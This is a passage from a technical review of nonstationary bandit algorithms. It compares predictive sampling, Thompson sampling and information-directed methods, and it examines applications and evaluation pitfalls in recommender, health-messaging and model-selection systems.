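$$\hat\theta_{t,a}=\mathbb{E}\left[R_{t,a}\mid H_{t-1},\ R_{t+1},R_{t+2},\dots=\text{the drawn future}\right]$$

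Future tosses are evidence about the present. If a coin lasts a long time and its next 50 tosses all land heads, it almost certainly lands heads now as well, but those tosses give very little information about the current coin when a new one arrives nearly every round. The table shows the values that predictive sampling can give the second coin, each with probability one half, when the learner hasn't tossed it recently.

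| Probability of a new coin per round | Value if the next toss in the drawn future is tails | Value if it is heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Thompson sampling draws 0 or 1 in every row. Predictive sampling tosses the second coin only if that coin's value can exceed 0.99, which requires a replacement probability below 0.02. Predictive sampling always tosses the first coin in the original game, which is optimal. It also always tosses the first coin in the game with many coins, and it earns at least 1−ε per round in the bandits from the worst-case theorem.

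Now suppose the replacement probability is 0.01, so a coin lasts 100 rounds on average. After the second coin lands tails, Thompson sampling tries it again about 18 rounds later on average. Predictive sampling waits more than 100 rounds, until a new coin has probably replaced it. By a rough calculation, always choosing the first coin would earn about 2.4 cents more per round than Thompson sampling and about 0.2 cents more than predictive sampling, so predictive sampling isn't optimal here.

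When reward distributions never change, predictive sampling makes the same choices as Thompson sampling. The share of successes in an infinite sequence of future rewards converges to the arm's mean, so drawing a future sequence is equivalent to drawing a mean from the posterior. Predictive sampling therefore keeps all the guarantees that Thompson sampling has in stationary bandits.

### Arms that drift

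Nobody can draw an infinite future in practice, but with normally distributed rewards there is a shortcut. Take the model in which each mean drifts but returns to a long-run average, with φ measuring how slowly it changes. As before, P is the posterior variance of an arm's current mean, v the variance of the drift per round and s the variance of the noise. Predictive sampling then draws from a bell curve with the same mean as the posterior but a smaller variance:

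$$\tilde P=\frac{\varphi^2P}{\varphi^2P+x}\,P,\qquad x=\tfrac12\left(a+\sqrt{a^2+4\varphi^2vs}\right),\qquad a=v+(1-\varphi^2)s$$

The quantity x is the drift in one round plus the uncertainty about the next round's mean that would remain after seeing all rewards from then on. If the mean never changes, x is 0 and the variance is P, as in Thompson sampling. If φ is 0, the variance is 0 and the learner never explores.

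For example, suppose the noise and the arm's true mean both have a variance of 1, and the long-run average is 0. The learner hasn't played the arm for a long time, so P is 1. The learner knows that the other arm has a mean of exactly 1.

| φ | Standard deviation of the draws | Probability of trying the uncertain arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Thompson sampling) | 1 | 15.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 14.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 9.2% |
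| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0% |

If two uncertain arms drift at different speeds, the learner gives wider draws to the slower one and so explores it more.

### A regret bound based on lasting information

The paper compares the learner with an oracle that sees all future rewards, but not the current round's, and plays the arm with the highest expected reward given that knowledge. In the two-coin game, this oracle always tosses the first coin, so predictive sampling has no regret. Dynamic regret would instead compare the learner with someone who knows the current coin and earns 99.5 cents.

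For K arms and rewards whose spread is at most σ, the regret of predictive sampling over T rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{2K\sigma^2\,T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the *predictive information* in round t. It measures how much the rewards of that round add to what all earlier rewards already tell about later ones. The proof has the same structure as Russo and Van Roy's for fixed rewards, with information about the future in place of information about the best arm.

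Like the entropy-rate bound, this one grows with √T when rewards never change and usually in proportion to T when the means keep changing. No algorithm can avoid linear growth in general, as the paper shows with a two-armed example in which every algorithm loses at least a constant amount per round compared with the oracle. But the bound falls to zero when the means change completely every round, because no information then lasts.

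In between, the theorem is much less informative. If the first coin lands heads with probability 0.9 instead of 0.99, the bound proves that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling only for replacement probabilities above 0.85, but the actual advantage begins at much lower probabilities. For any replacement probability above 0.2, the second coin's value stays below 0.9, so predictive sampling always tosses the first coin and earns an average of 90 cents per toss. With a replacement probability of 0.5, Thompson sampling earns about 74 cents by direct calculation.

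### Simulations of predictive sampling

*Nonstationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Van Roy and Xu, 2023), an earlier version of the work, compared predictive sampling with Thompson sampling over 1,000 rounds on two drifting arms whose means had a long-run average of 0 and a variance of 1. Predictive sampling earned more for every combination of φ values between 0.1 and 0.9. Neither algorithm averaged much above 0.2 per round, while always choosing the better arm would have earned about 0.56.

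With yes/no rewards, the shortcut is only approximate. After every round, the learner approximates its posterior with a normal distribution. It also treats rewards as normally distributed and samples only a limited number of future rounds. In tests with three arms, this version also earned more than a similarly approximated Thompson sampling. But both had average rewards between about 0.475 and 0.575, and random choice earns 0.5, so the differences were at most a few percent.

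*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared predictive sampling with Thompson sampling at five levels of information durability. Predictive sampling chose the arm with the highest estimate more often and earned more reward. The choice between the two algorithms mattered more when information was less durable.

A more revealing test had two arms. One had a mean that averaged 0.65 and changed almost completely in each round, and the other had a mean that averaged 0.55 and changed slowly. The slow arm's mean had a standard deviation of 0.15, so it was above 0.65 about a quarter of the time, often for many rounds in a row. A stationary version of Thompson sampling gradually abandoned the slow arm. Discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB and Rexp3 played it often, whether its mean was high or low. Predictive sampling played it less than they did overall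 and more when its mean was high, and it earned the most reward.

The comparison favored predictive sampling, which knew the exact process behind the means, apart from a cut-off that kept rewards between 0 and 1. The two UCB algorithms set their memory length using formulas based on the number of breakpoints. When a mean moves in every round, nearly every round is a breakpoint, so these formulas give a memory of only a few rounds, and the slow arm needed one many times longer.

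### Looking for the best arms of later rounds

Predictive sampling plays an arm only if some plausible future would make that arm look best now. It has no reason to try an arm that is certainly bad today but reveals something about tomorrow. In September 2026, *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* introduced a method for such cases, called FIDS. In each round, it chooses the probabilities π(a) of playing each arm so as to maximize

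$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathbb{E}_t[R_{t,a}]\;+\;\sigma\sqrt{2K\sum_a \pi(a)\,I_t\big(A^*_{t+1},\dots,A^*_T;\,R_{t,a}\big)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward in the current round. $I_t$ measures how much, on average, seeing the reward of arm a would reduce the learner's uncertainty about the best arms of all later rounds. The factor σ√(2K) converts information into reward. It comes from the upper bound on Thompson sampling's information ratio, so FIDS gives up as much reward for information about later rounds as Thompson sampling might have to give up for information about the current one. There is always an optimal set of probabilities that uses at most two arms.

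The method adapts Russo and Van Roy's *information-directed sampling* (IDS), which chooses arms by weighing the expected loss against information about the current best arm.

If the best arm keeps changing, the regret of FIDS satisfies

$$D_T\le 2\sigma\sqrt{2K\,T\,H(A^*_1,\dots,A^*_T)}$$

which is twice the bound for Thompson sampling. The factor of two comes from comparing the methods round by round. FIDS maximizes reward plus bonus, so its loss is at most its own bonus plus whatever Thompson sampling loses beyond the bonus that Thompson sampling would have earned. Added up over the run, the bonuses of FIDS can't exceed the original bound. The excess loss of Thompson sampling comes from information that concerns only the current best arm, and it can't exceed the original bound either.

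The bound alone gives no reason to prefer FIDS, but two examples do. In the first, a fair coin decides before each round whether the two arms have means of 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4. Nothing in one round helps predict the next, so FIDS always plays the first arm and earns an average of 0.35 per round. Thompson sampling plays both arms equally often and earns 0.325, while IDS earns 0.3294. Predictive sampling would do as well as FIDS. Ordinary Thompson sampling with two counts per arm would too, after a short period of learning, because this bandit is stationary by Liu, Kuang and Van Roy's definition.

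Only FIDS has a clear advantage in the second example, the *magic arm*. A run lasts 100 rounds, and the means change once, after round 50. In the first half, one of five arms has a mean of 0.9 and the other four have 0.4. The sixth arm has a mean of k/7, where k is the index, from 1 to 6, of the arm that will be best in the second half. After the change, arm k has a mean of 3 and the others have 0.5.

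The sixth arm is never the best in the first half, because its mean is at most 0.86. Thompson sampling and IDS therefore don't look for the number, and predictive sampling wouldn't either, since every future it draws contains an arm with mean 0.9. FIDS plays the sixth arm to find the number, so it has more regret than the others in the first half and almost none in the second.

By a rough calculation, about four plays of the sixth arm are enough to identify the number despite the noise, and each loses 0.4 on average, or about 1.6 in total. A learner that has to try the arms in turn to find the new best one tests 2.5 wrong arms on average and loses 2.5 on each, or about 6 in total.

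### Training a network to choose

FIDS requires a probability for every possible sequence of future best arms, and six arms with 50 rounds to go have about 8 × 10³⁸ sequences. The paper therefore trains a network with the GPT-2 language-model architecture on simulated runs to predict rewards and the best arms of only the next k rounds. With six arms and k = 5, that leaves 7,776 sequences. To estimate how much an arm would reveal, the program generates 16 possible rewards from it and measures how much more certain the network's predictions become after each one.

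The first test had three arms and 50 independent pairs of rounds. In the first round of each pair, the third arm's reward encoded which arm would be best in the second round. The trained network learned to play the third arm first and then the arm it indicated. Played perfectly, this strategy earns about 65 over the 100 rounds, while a learner that ignores the signal earns about 42. The networks trained to imitate Thompson sampling and IDS never learned to use the signal.

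In the second test, the means again changed after round 50, and playing a poor arm revealed which two of the six arms would then be best. When the signal was exact, the network that looked five rounds ahead matched the others in the first half and then concentrated on the right two arms. When the signal was noisy, looking five rounds ahead worked better than looking fewer rounds ahead, because the learner needed several plays to read the signal.

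A limited view also keeps the learner from preparing for later changes. Before round 46, the best arms for the next five rounds all belong to the first half, so a network that looks five rounds ahead gives no value to the signal. A network that looks one round ahead gives it none before round 50. The paper describes a training method that removes this limit but doesn't report a test of it.

### How much there is to gain

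Both methods depend on a prior for how the environment changes. In the experiments, predictive sampling received the true drift and noise settings, and the data for the FIDS networks came from the same kind of environment as the test. If the prior is wrong about how long information stays useful, the methods will explore the wrong arms. A learner that believes an arm changes in every round may never try it, and so never find out that it changes slowly, whereas Thompson sampling would keep trying it.

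Even with the right model, predictive sampling doesn't always respond to how long information stays useful. Suppose an arm gives noiseless rewards and its mean changes every τ rounds but stays constant in between. The next round's reward usually reveals the current mean exactly, whether that mean will last two more rounds or two thousand. In most rounds, predictive sampling therefore draws the same values as Thompson sampling, however short τ is. It measures how closely the near future resembles the present rather than how long the learner can benefit from a discovery.

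Min and Russo take another approach, which they call *satisficing*. If the best arm changes too fast to follow, the learner can aim for a less ambitious sequence of arms that changes more slowly. Their theorem shows that a modified Thompson sampling can compete with any such sequence that has a low entropy rate, but someone has to choose a suitable one. In the two-coin game, the sequence could be the first coin in every round, which has an entropy rate of zero.

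The coin games, the memoryless bandit and the magic arm were designed to make the flaw as clear as possible. In most applications, information lasts for many rounds and predictive sampling has a smaller advantage. For example, one headline might have a known click rate of 6%, while another's drifts slowly around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. At φ = 0.9999, the drifting rate changes substantially over about 10,000 visitors. If we treat clicks as roughly normal, then after a long break from showing the drifting headline, Thompson sampling shows it to 16% of visitors and predictive sampling to 12%, or nearly 15% if φ = 0.99999.

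*Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the gain on recommendation data. Its algorithm, NeuralPES, doesn't need a hand-written model of how rewards change. It trains several neural networks to predict rewards and picks one at random in each round, which approximates Thompson sampling. A second kind of network forecasts the state of the chosen network two steps later. A third learns how well that future version predicts the current reward, so forecasts that don't last have little influence on the choice of action.

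The NeuralPES experiments replayed a week of visits to Microsoft News by 10,000 users and two months of data from a short-video app, and simulated drifting rewards. The table compares NeuralPES with approximate Thompson sampling and with the best of three sliding-window algorithms.

| Test | Approximate Thompson sampling | Best with a window | NeuralPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drift, average reward | 0.5683 | 0.5741 | 0.5850 |
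| Microsoft News, click rate | 15.03% | 15.13% | 15.52% |
| Short videos, average rating | 1.2614 | 1.3172 | 1.3421 |

NeuralPES did 2% to 3% better than the best windowed algorithm in each test. On the short videos, a window alone brought most of the improvement over Thompson sampling. When Zhu and colleagues removed the third network, which estimates how long information will last, performance fell sharply, so forecasting the change wasn't enough on its own. NeuralPES also did worse without a technique that keeps networks able to learn over long runs, which suggests that not all of its advantage comes from better exploration.

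## Learning systems whose rewards change

Most of the results so far come from simulations, but the NeuralPES experiments replayed logs from real platforms, and companies also run Thompson sampling on live traffic. Evidence from simulations, replayed logs and live traffic supports different conclusions.

In a simulation, the researcher sets every arm's mean reward in every round and can calculate regret exactly, but the result is useful only if the simulated changes are realistic. Even a simulation based on field data can leave out change. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) took the open rates of marketing messages from a real campaign, treated them as the true rates and simulated Thompson sampling on them. With 30 AI-refined messages, 10 human-written ones and 100,000 impressions, Thompson sampling had 66% less regret than always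 sending the best human-written message. It was hardly better than an even split at identifying the best message. The simulated rates never changed, so the result doesn't show how well Thompson sampling adapts to change. The gaps between the rates may also be too large, because the highest of 40 noisy estimates is usually an overestimate.

A log from a real site records real changes in rewards, but it shows only the reward of the option each visitor saw. If the site chose options at random, a researcher can run a new algorithm through the log and keep only the rounds in which its choice matches the logged one. With 20 articles shown equally often, about one round in 20 matches, so a million visits yield about 50,000 rounds. An article whose appeal fades over 100,000 visits then fades over about 5,000 of the algorithm's rounds, which favors algorithms that forget quickly. Having fewer rounds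 also makes the results noisier.

A live test includes real changes and delays. Nobody knows the true means, so the test measures the difference from a control group instead of regret. The control group usually gets whatever the company was using before.

### Thumbnails and robots

*Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that chooses thumbnails for billions of short videos whose creators didn't supply one. The platform used to show a fixed frame from the middle of each video. The new system divides each video into equal segments, takes the best-looking frame from each segment, and runs a separate bandit for every video with these frames as the arms. The reward is 1 if the viewer starts watching properly and 0 if the viewer skips or ignores the video.

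An image model scores each frame, and the score determines the frame's prior. If frames with similar scores have succeeded 5% of the time and the prior should count as much as 100 impressions, the frame starts at Beta(5, 95). The system then adds up successes and failures and never removes any. This update is ordinary Thompson sampling, which reacts slowly to change because it keeps the full history, although Han and colleagues write that live learning lets the algorithm adapt to changing preferences.

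The worldwide launch brought statistically significant gains in discovery visits and engagement, although the system doesn't forget old data. It may not need to if most videos get their views within a short time. Each new video starts a new bandit without old data, so the turnover of videos partly limits the age of the data, as a window would.

The set of arms can also change when a new one is added. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on the gaming platform Roblox, where creators add thumbnails to games that already have some. After each addition, the existing system discarded the data on all the old thumbnails and restarted every arm at Beta(1, 1).

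Keeping the old data while giving a new option a flat prior can be even worse, because production systems often update their posteriors only every two to eight hours. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, five thumbnails had success rates of 5% to 9%, and a sixth with a rate of 1% joined halfway through. A draw from Beta(1, 1) exceeds 9% about 91% of the time, so the new thumbnail gets about 91% of the traffic until the next update. With 10,000 impressions per update, that loses roughly 0.91 × 0.08 × 10,000 ≈ 730 successes. Over all 100,000 impressions, the flat prior got 8,034 successes and the best version of their method got 8,798, so this one batch accounts for most of the difference.

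One method chooses a new arm's prior so that its draw beats the current best arm's draw with a set probability ε. Suppose the best thumbnail has had 10,000 impressions with a 9% success rate, ε is 3%, and the new thumbnail's prior should weigh a tenth as much as the best one's data. The method then gives a prior of about Beta(72, 928), equivalent to 1,000 impressions with a 7.2% success rate.

This caution delays the discovery of good thumbnails. By a rough calculation, a new thumbnail with a true success rate of 12% would get 3% of the traffic in the first batch, about 20% in the second and nearly all of it in the third. With 10,000 impressions per batch, the delay would lose about 530 successes. A flat prior would lose about 30, because it would show the new thumbnail to almost everyone at once. The method is therefore useful when most new thumbnails are worse than the current best.

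Zhao and colleagues ran a live test for 20 days, with ε at 3% in one group of games and 10% in another. Compared with the full reset, their method raised the rate of qualified plays by up to 0.20% and reduced what they call regretted impressions by 21%. The method both kept the old data and used a less optimistic prior, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. It also doesn't show whether a milder form of forgetting would have done better than keeping everything.

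*What you reward is what you learn* (2026) used Thompson sampling to choose how a robot speaks to people in public. The rewards were yes/no judgments by third parties and ratings by the people who had talked to the robot. The algorithm includes a discount factor for changing rewards, but the reported results use a value of 1, so older rewards count as much as recent ones.

None of these three systems used a window, a discount factor below 1 or a change detector. Their results support using Thompson sampling in practice, but they don't show which of these methods works best when rewards change.

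### Late rewards and rare clicks

Most of the algorithms in the earlier sections see each reward before making the next choice, but on a large site, thousands of people may visit before the first reward arrives. UCB always plays the arm with the highest score, so it gives all of these visitors the same option. Han and colleagues chose Thompson sampling partly for this reason. If one frame has a 0.7 posterior probability of being best and another has 0.3, about 7,000 of the next 10,000 visitors see the first and 3,000 see the second, even if no feedback arrives in the meantime.

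Late rewards also limit how quickly the system can respond to a change. If the system updates every 10,000 impressions and the leading thumbnail's success rate falls to 3 percentage points below its rival's just after an update, the system can lose up to 300 successes before any algorithm could react. A window shorter than the time between updates wouldn't help.

Forgetting old data can also worsen the bias that late rewards cause. Suppose 4% of visitors buy something, always one day after their visit, and the system records each visit as a failure until the purchase arrives. In a four-day window, one day's visits are all recorded as failures, so the measured rate is 3%. With a 100-day history, it would be 3.96%. An option that has just gained traffic looks worst, because a larger share of its visits are recent. The system can avoid this bias by leaving out visits from the last day.

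Rare clicks make changes hard to detect even when feedback is immediate. If an arm's click rate falls from 6% to 5%, the average evidence per impression is kl(0.05, 0.06) ≈ 0.00094. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the old rate takes about 7,400 impressions of that arm, even if the learner knows the exact old rate and when the change may have happened. A drop from 6% to 3% takes about 710.

The time needed to detect a drop depends on traffic. For a video with 200 views a day, the smaller drop would take 37 days to detect, so a separate change detector for each video would be useless for most videos. For a thumbnail with a million views a day, it would take about 11 minutes, and most of the delay would come from the hours between updates. A system with both kinds of item may do better with a shared model of how items age than with a separate detector for each.

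### Unfair comparisons

The weekday and weekend example showed that uneven traffic can make the worse option look better when all options change together. In a live system, this error can also affect the next day's traffic.

Suppose a site shows headlines A and B to 10,000 visitors a day and updates its posteriors every night. A's click rate is always one percentage point higher than B's. On the first day the rates are 10% and 9%, but interest in the story then falls and they drop to 5% and 4%. The table uses average numbers of clicks.

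| Day | Visitors who see A | Visitors who see B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's overall rate so far | B's overall rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 450 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 9,600 | 400 | 480 | 16 | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| 3 | almost none | almost all | about 0 | about 400 | 6.7% | 5.6% |

After the first night, the posterior probability that A is the better headline is about 96%, so Thompson sampling shows it to 9,600 people. Interest is low when those visitors come, which pulls down A's average. Most of B's data still comes from the good day, so on day 3 the site switches almost everyone to B, the worse headline, and loses 100 clicks. It switches back on day 4, once B's average has fallen too.

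A window of one day would have avoided most of this. On day 3, the site would have compared the two headlines using only data from day 2, when both had low rates, and would have shown A to about 80% of visitors.

The site can also correct the comparison by giving each visitor a weight of 1 divided by the probability of seeing that headline on that day. This makes both days count equally for both headlines. After two days, the corrected rates are 7.5% for A and 6.5% for B, which gives the true difference of one percentage point. The system must record the probabilities it used, and none may be close to zero. B's corrected rate for day 2 depends on only 16 clicks and has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the difference between the headlines.

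Comparisons between whole systems can go wrong in the same way. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), which isn't about bandits, reports live tests of two ways to train a recommendation model, one in the first half of March and the other in the last week. Each test had a control group from the same dates, and the paper warns against comparing the two results directly.

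Testing a bandit also requires separate data for the treatment and control groups. If a game's visitors were split evenly between the groups but all their clicks trained the same posteriors, the control group would benefit from what the new method learned. Zhao and colleagues therefore assigned whole games, rather than individual users, to the groups.

### Messages that lose their effect

In the examples so far, rewards change for outside reasons. A health app causes some of the change itself, because people start to ignore a reminder that they see too often and may respond again after a break. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* models this with two quantities for each message. One is its lasting effect θ, which never changes. The other is a state x, which depends on how often the app has sent the message. In the simplest version, the expected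 reward is θ + x, and the state follows

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,\pi_t + K$$

where $\pi_t$ is 1 if the app sends the message in round t and 0 otherwise. A, B and K are known constants.

For example, suppose a message asks office workers to stand up and initially reduces sitting by 3 minutes, so θ = 3 and x = 0. With A = 0.9, B = −0.3 and K = 0, each message lowers x by 0.3, and a tenth of the lost effect returns in each round. After five messages in a row, the effect has fallen to about 1.8 minutes. After ten rounds without the message, it recovers to about 2.6 minutes. If the app sent the message in every round, the effect would approach zero.

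ROGUE-TS, the algorithm built on this model, keeps a joint posterior over θ and the current x for each message. In each round, it does the following:

1. For every message, draw a pair (θ, x) and calculate the expected reward.
2. Send the message with the highest value.
3. Update the posterior of that message with the observed reward.
4. Move every message's state forward by the formula, including those the app didn't send.

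When rewards and beliefs are normally distributed, steps 3 and 4 are a Kalman filter. The formula determines each future state exactly, and only θ and the starting value of x are unknown. Old rewards therefore remain useful, unlike in the drift model, where they gradually became less informative because the mean moved at random. A window or a discount factor would discard good evidence.

Regret can therefore grow more slowly than T even though the rewards keep changing. The paper proves a Bayesian regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$, up to a small logarithmic factor. The proof compares Thompson sampling with confidence intervals around each message's predicted reward. These intervals narrow with the fourth root of the number of times the app has sent the message, and summing their widths over T rounds gives $T^{3/4}$, so making a trial 16 times as long roughly halves the bound on regret per round.

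The bound holds only if the formula for x is correct. In each round, it also compares the learner with whichever message is best given how worn out the messages already are. A plan that saved the strongest message for when it matters most could do better than this benchmark.

In the first simulation, with 20,000 rounds, ROGUE-TS had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, Rexp3 and a UCB algorithm that uses the same model. Ordinary Thompson sampling did worst. However, the simulation drew all the constants from between 0 and 1, so B was positive and playing an arm made its later rewards higher, which is the opposite of a message wearing out.

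The second simulation used data from a trial in which office workers received a prompt to stand, a prompt to move or no message every half hour. The reward was the reduction in sitting time over the next half hour. The researchers fitted the model to these data and simulated 1,000 decisions per run. (The paper equates this to about a month of work, but at 16 decisions per workday it is more than 12 weeks.) According to the paper, ROGUE-TS gained nearly one minute of standing per half hour over the next best algorithm. But the paper also reports that the regret of ROGUE-TS only approached that of the UCB algorithm with the same model by the end, so the gain is probably over the algorithms without the model.

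The experiments tested ROGUE-TS only on simulated workers, who behaved exactly as its model assumed. The results therefore show how much the model helps when it is correct.

### Keeping enough data to test the treatment

A health trial must also show whether the messages work for people in general. An algorithm that quickly stops sending the weaker ones may leave too little data for this. The paper's solution is *clipping*, which means keeping the probability of every arm above a minimum $p_{\min}$. With N participants, T decisions each and rewards with standard deviation σ, the theorem requires

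$$p_{\min} \ge \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1+A}{1-A} + \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_1+z_2)^2}{N\,\delta^2}\right)$$

for A between 0 and 1. Here δ is the smallest difference in θ that the trial should detect, while $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on the acceptable rates of false positives and missed effects. The first term in the brackets is there because the starting state is unknown, which makes it harder to separate a message's lasting effect from its temporary one.

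In one of the paper's simulations there are 15 participants, 90 decisions, three arms and δ = 1. For a participant with A = 0.9 and σ = 1.5, the formula gives

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{19 + 3.2}{90} \approx 25\%$$

With three arms, no arm's selection probability can then exceed about 51%, so the algorithm has little room to favor the best message. With A = 0.5, the minimum selection probability is only about 7%.

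Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. With unlimited participants and A = 0.9, the minimum would still be 19/90 ≈ 21%, although the paper suggests that a large enough trial makes clipping negligible. A longer trial helps more, because clipping changes at most about 44 decisions per person in this example, however many decisions there are. That is about half the decisions in a 90-decision trial and about 5% in a 900-decision trial.

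In simulations, the clipped algorithms detected the effects reliably and had lower regret than choosing messages at random. The unclipped algorithms had even lower regret but didn't reach the required statistical power. Clipping also keeps the probabilities away from zero, which the correction in the headline example requires.

### Options that improve with training

Using an option can also make it better. When a company chooses between several machine-learning models that are still in training, each use trains the chosen model further and raises its accuracy. This is a *rising bandit*, in which an arm's mean reward depends on how many times the learner has played it and never falls. The usual benchmark is the best single arm over the whole run, because the arm that ends up best may perform poorly at first.

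Suppose model A succeeds with probability 0.5 on every use, while model B starts at 0.2 and improves by 0.001 with each use until it reaches 0.8. Over 50,000 rounds, always using B would be best. By the formula ln T/kl, ordinary Thompson sampling uses B only about 75 times, but B needs 300 uses to match A. The learner therefore earns nearly 15,000 less reward than it would by always using B.

For rising bandits, Fiandri and colleagues measure this difficulty by σ, the number of plays the best arm needs before its average reward exceeds every other arm's final mean. Here σ is about 600, because B's early failures hold down its average long after its current mean has passed 0.5. The researchers prove that for every algorithm there is a problem where regret must grow in proportion to σ, even if rewards contain no randomness. If nothing limits σ, it can be as large as T, the length of the run,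 and no algorithm can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

Their solution is to play every arm a fixed number of times before starting Thompson sampling. If that number is at least σ, the expected number of plays of a worse arm is at most of order

$$\sigma + \frac{\ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the difference between the best arm's average after σ plays and the worse arm's final mean. Without the forced plays, the guarantee for Beta posteriors contains terms above $10^{90}$ in the example with models A and B. With 600 forced plays each, the learner could find B at a loss of a few hundred. The catch is that it must know roughly how long the best arm takes to improve.

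A sliding window also helps, because it drops an arm's early failures and makes the learner try neglected arms again. In a simulation with 15 arms and 100,000 rounds, windowed Thompson sampling had lower regret throughout than R-ed-UCB, an algorithm designed for rising bandits. The versions with 2,000 forced plays per arm spent 30,000 rounds on those plays and caught up with R-ed-UCB only after about 50,000 rounds. Ordinary Thompson sampling with Beta posteriors also beat R-ed-UCB, but its regret was still rising at the end, while that of the windowed Beta version had flattened.

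The other experiment used film reviews from IMDB. Each arm was a classifier that learned from one more review whenever the algorithm chose it, and the reward was 1 if it predicted the review's label correctly. Ordinary Thompson sampling had lower regret over 50,000 rounds than R-ed-UCB, Rexp3 and a sliding-window version of KL-UCB. Fiandri and colleagues explain this by a low σ. If the best classifier outperforms the others early, ordinary Thompson sampling can find it without special changes. A company whose models improve at similar speeds could therefore reasonably start with ordinary Thompson sampling, but a large model that learns slowly at first may need forced plays.

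### Search strategies that share a model

In *AutoDiscover* (Vares, 2025), the arms are nine strategies for choosing which scientific paper an expert should read next. Someone writing a systematic review may have to check thousands of papers to find a few dozen relevant ones. Software can speed this up by predicting which papers are relevant, but it needs labeled examples first. The strategies include choosing the paper with the highest predicted relevance, the one whose prediction is least certain, or the one least similar to the papers already checked. The reward is 1 if the expert finds the chosen paper relevant.

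The value of a strategy changes for two reasons. First, the predictions come from a neural network that uses the links between papers, authors and topics, and the system retrains it after every ten labels. Second, the supply of relevant papers runs out. If a review has 30 relevant papers and the expert has found 29, even the best strategy will rarely succeed. All nine strategies share one network and one pool of papers, so playing any arm changes the value of the others, which means the arms are neither rested nor restless.

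Vares uses discounted Thompson sampling with a discount factor between 0.88 and 1. Its written update rule, like that of Dynamic Thompson sampling, discounts only the arm the agent plays, but the recorded counts also shrink for idle arms. As a result, the agent still sometimes retries a strategy that may have improved since the last retraining.

The system also discounts the initial counts of 1, down to a small minimum. If both counts fall far below 1, most draws from the posterior are close to 0 or 1, so the agent soon tries the arm again, perhaps more often than is useful. Vares built a dashboard that plots each arm's counts, draws and results, which lets developers spot this kind of behavior.

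The experiments replayed 26 finished reviews. Because the experts had already labeled every paper, no rounds were lost, as they are when replaying a click log. Vares compared AutoDiscover with two simpler methods that use word frequencies, naive Bayes and logistic regression. The main measure was *discovery rate efficiency*, the share of relevant papers found divided by the share of all papers checked.

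| Average over 26 reviews | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | AutoDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate efficiency | 5.3 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Relevant papers found in the first 200 | 71% | 72% | 58% |
| Relevant papers found in the first 500 | 84% | 84% | 85% |

The efficiency figures make AutoDiscover look much better than it was, apparently because the methods stopped at different points. AutoDiscover stopped after 500 papers, while the simpler methods, judging by their low scores, often continued much further, when few relevant papers were left. In the Walker_2018 review, AutoDiscover had an efficiency of 26.4 and logistic regression only 1.3. But after 500 papers, AutoDiscover had found 27% of the relevant ones and logistic regression had found 98%, which would have given logistic regression an efficiency of about 94.

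Some other differences in the set-up favored the simpler methods, and some favored AutoDiscover. AutoDiscover usually started from a single relevant paper, while the simpler methods started with 5 relevant and 10 irrelevant ones. But Vares ran AutoDiscover with 80 different settings on each review and reported the one with the highest efficiency. Someone starting a new review couldn't choose settings this way, because the labels wouldn't exist yet.

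In one review, AutoDiscover found no new relevant papers when it could only choose the paper its network rated highest. With all nine strategies, it found 95% of them after checking 4.9% of the papers. This is good evidence that exploration helps when there are few labels. The comparison doesn't test discounting, because it included neither ordinary Thompson sampling over the same strategies nor any other bandit algorithm.

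Vares also states a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KTV}$, up to logarithms, for discounted Thompson sampling. This bound can't be correct in general, because for two arms and a variation budget of 1 it grows as $\sqrt{T}$, while Besbes and colleagues proved that every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$. The theorem's extra condition, that the best arm always leads by some minimum gap, doesn't resolve the conflict. The hard problems in Besbes and colleagues' proof satisfy it with gaps of about $T^{-1/3}$, and the stated bound depends on the gap only through a logarithm. Vares's proof sketch includes how far the means move within a block of rounds but doesn't multiply this by the number of rounds in which the learner acts on outdated estimates.
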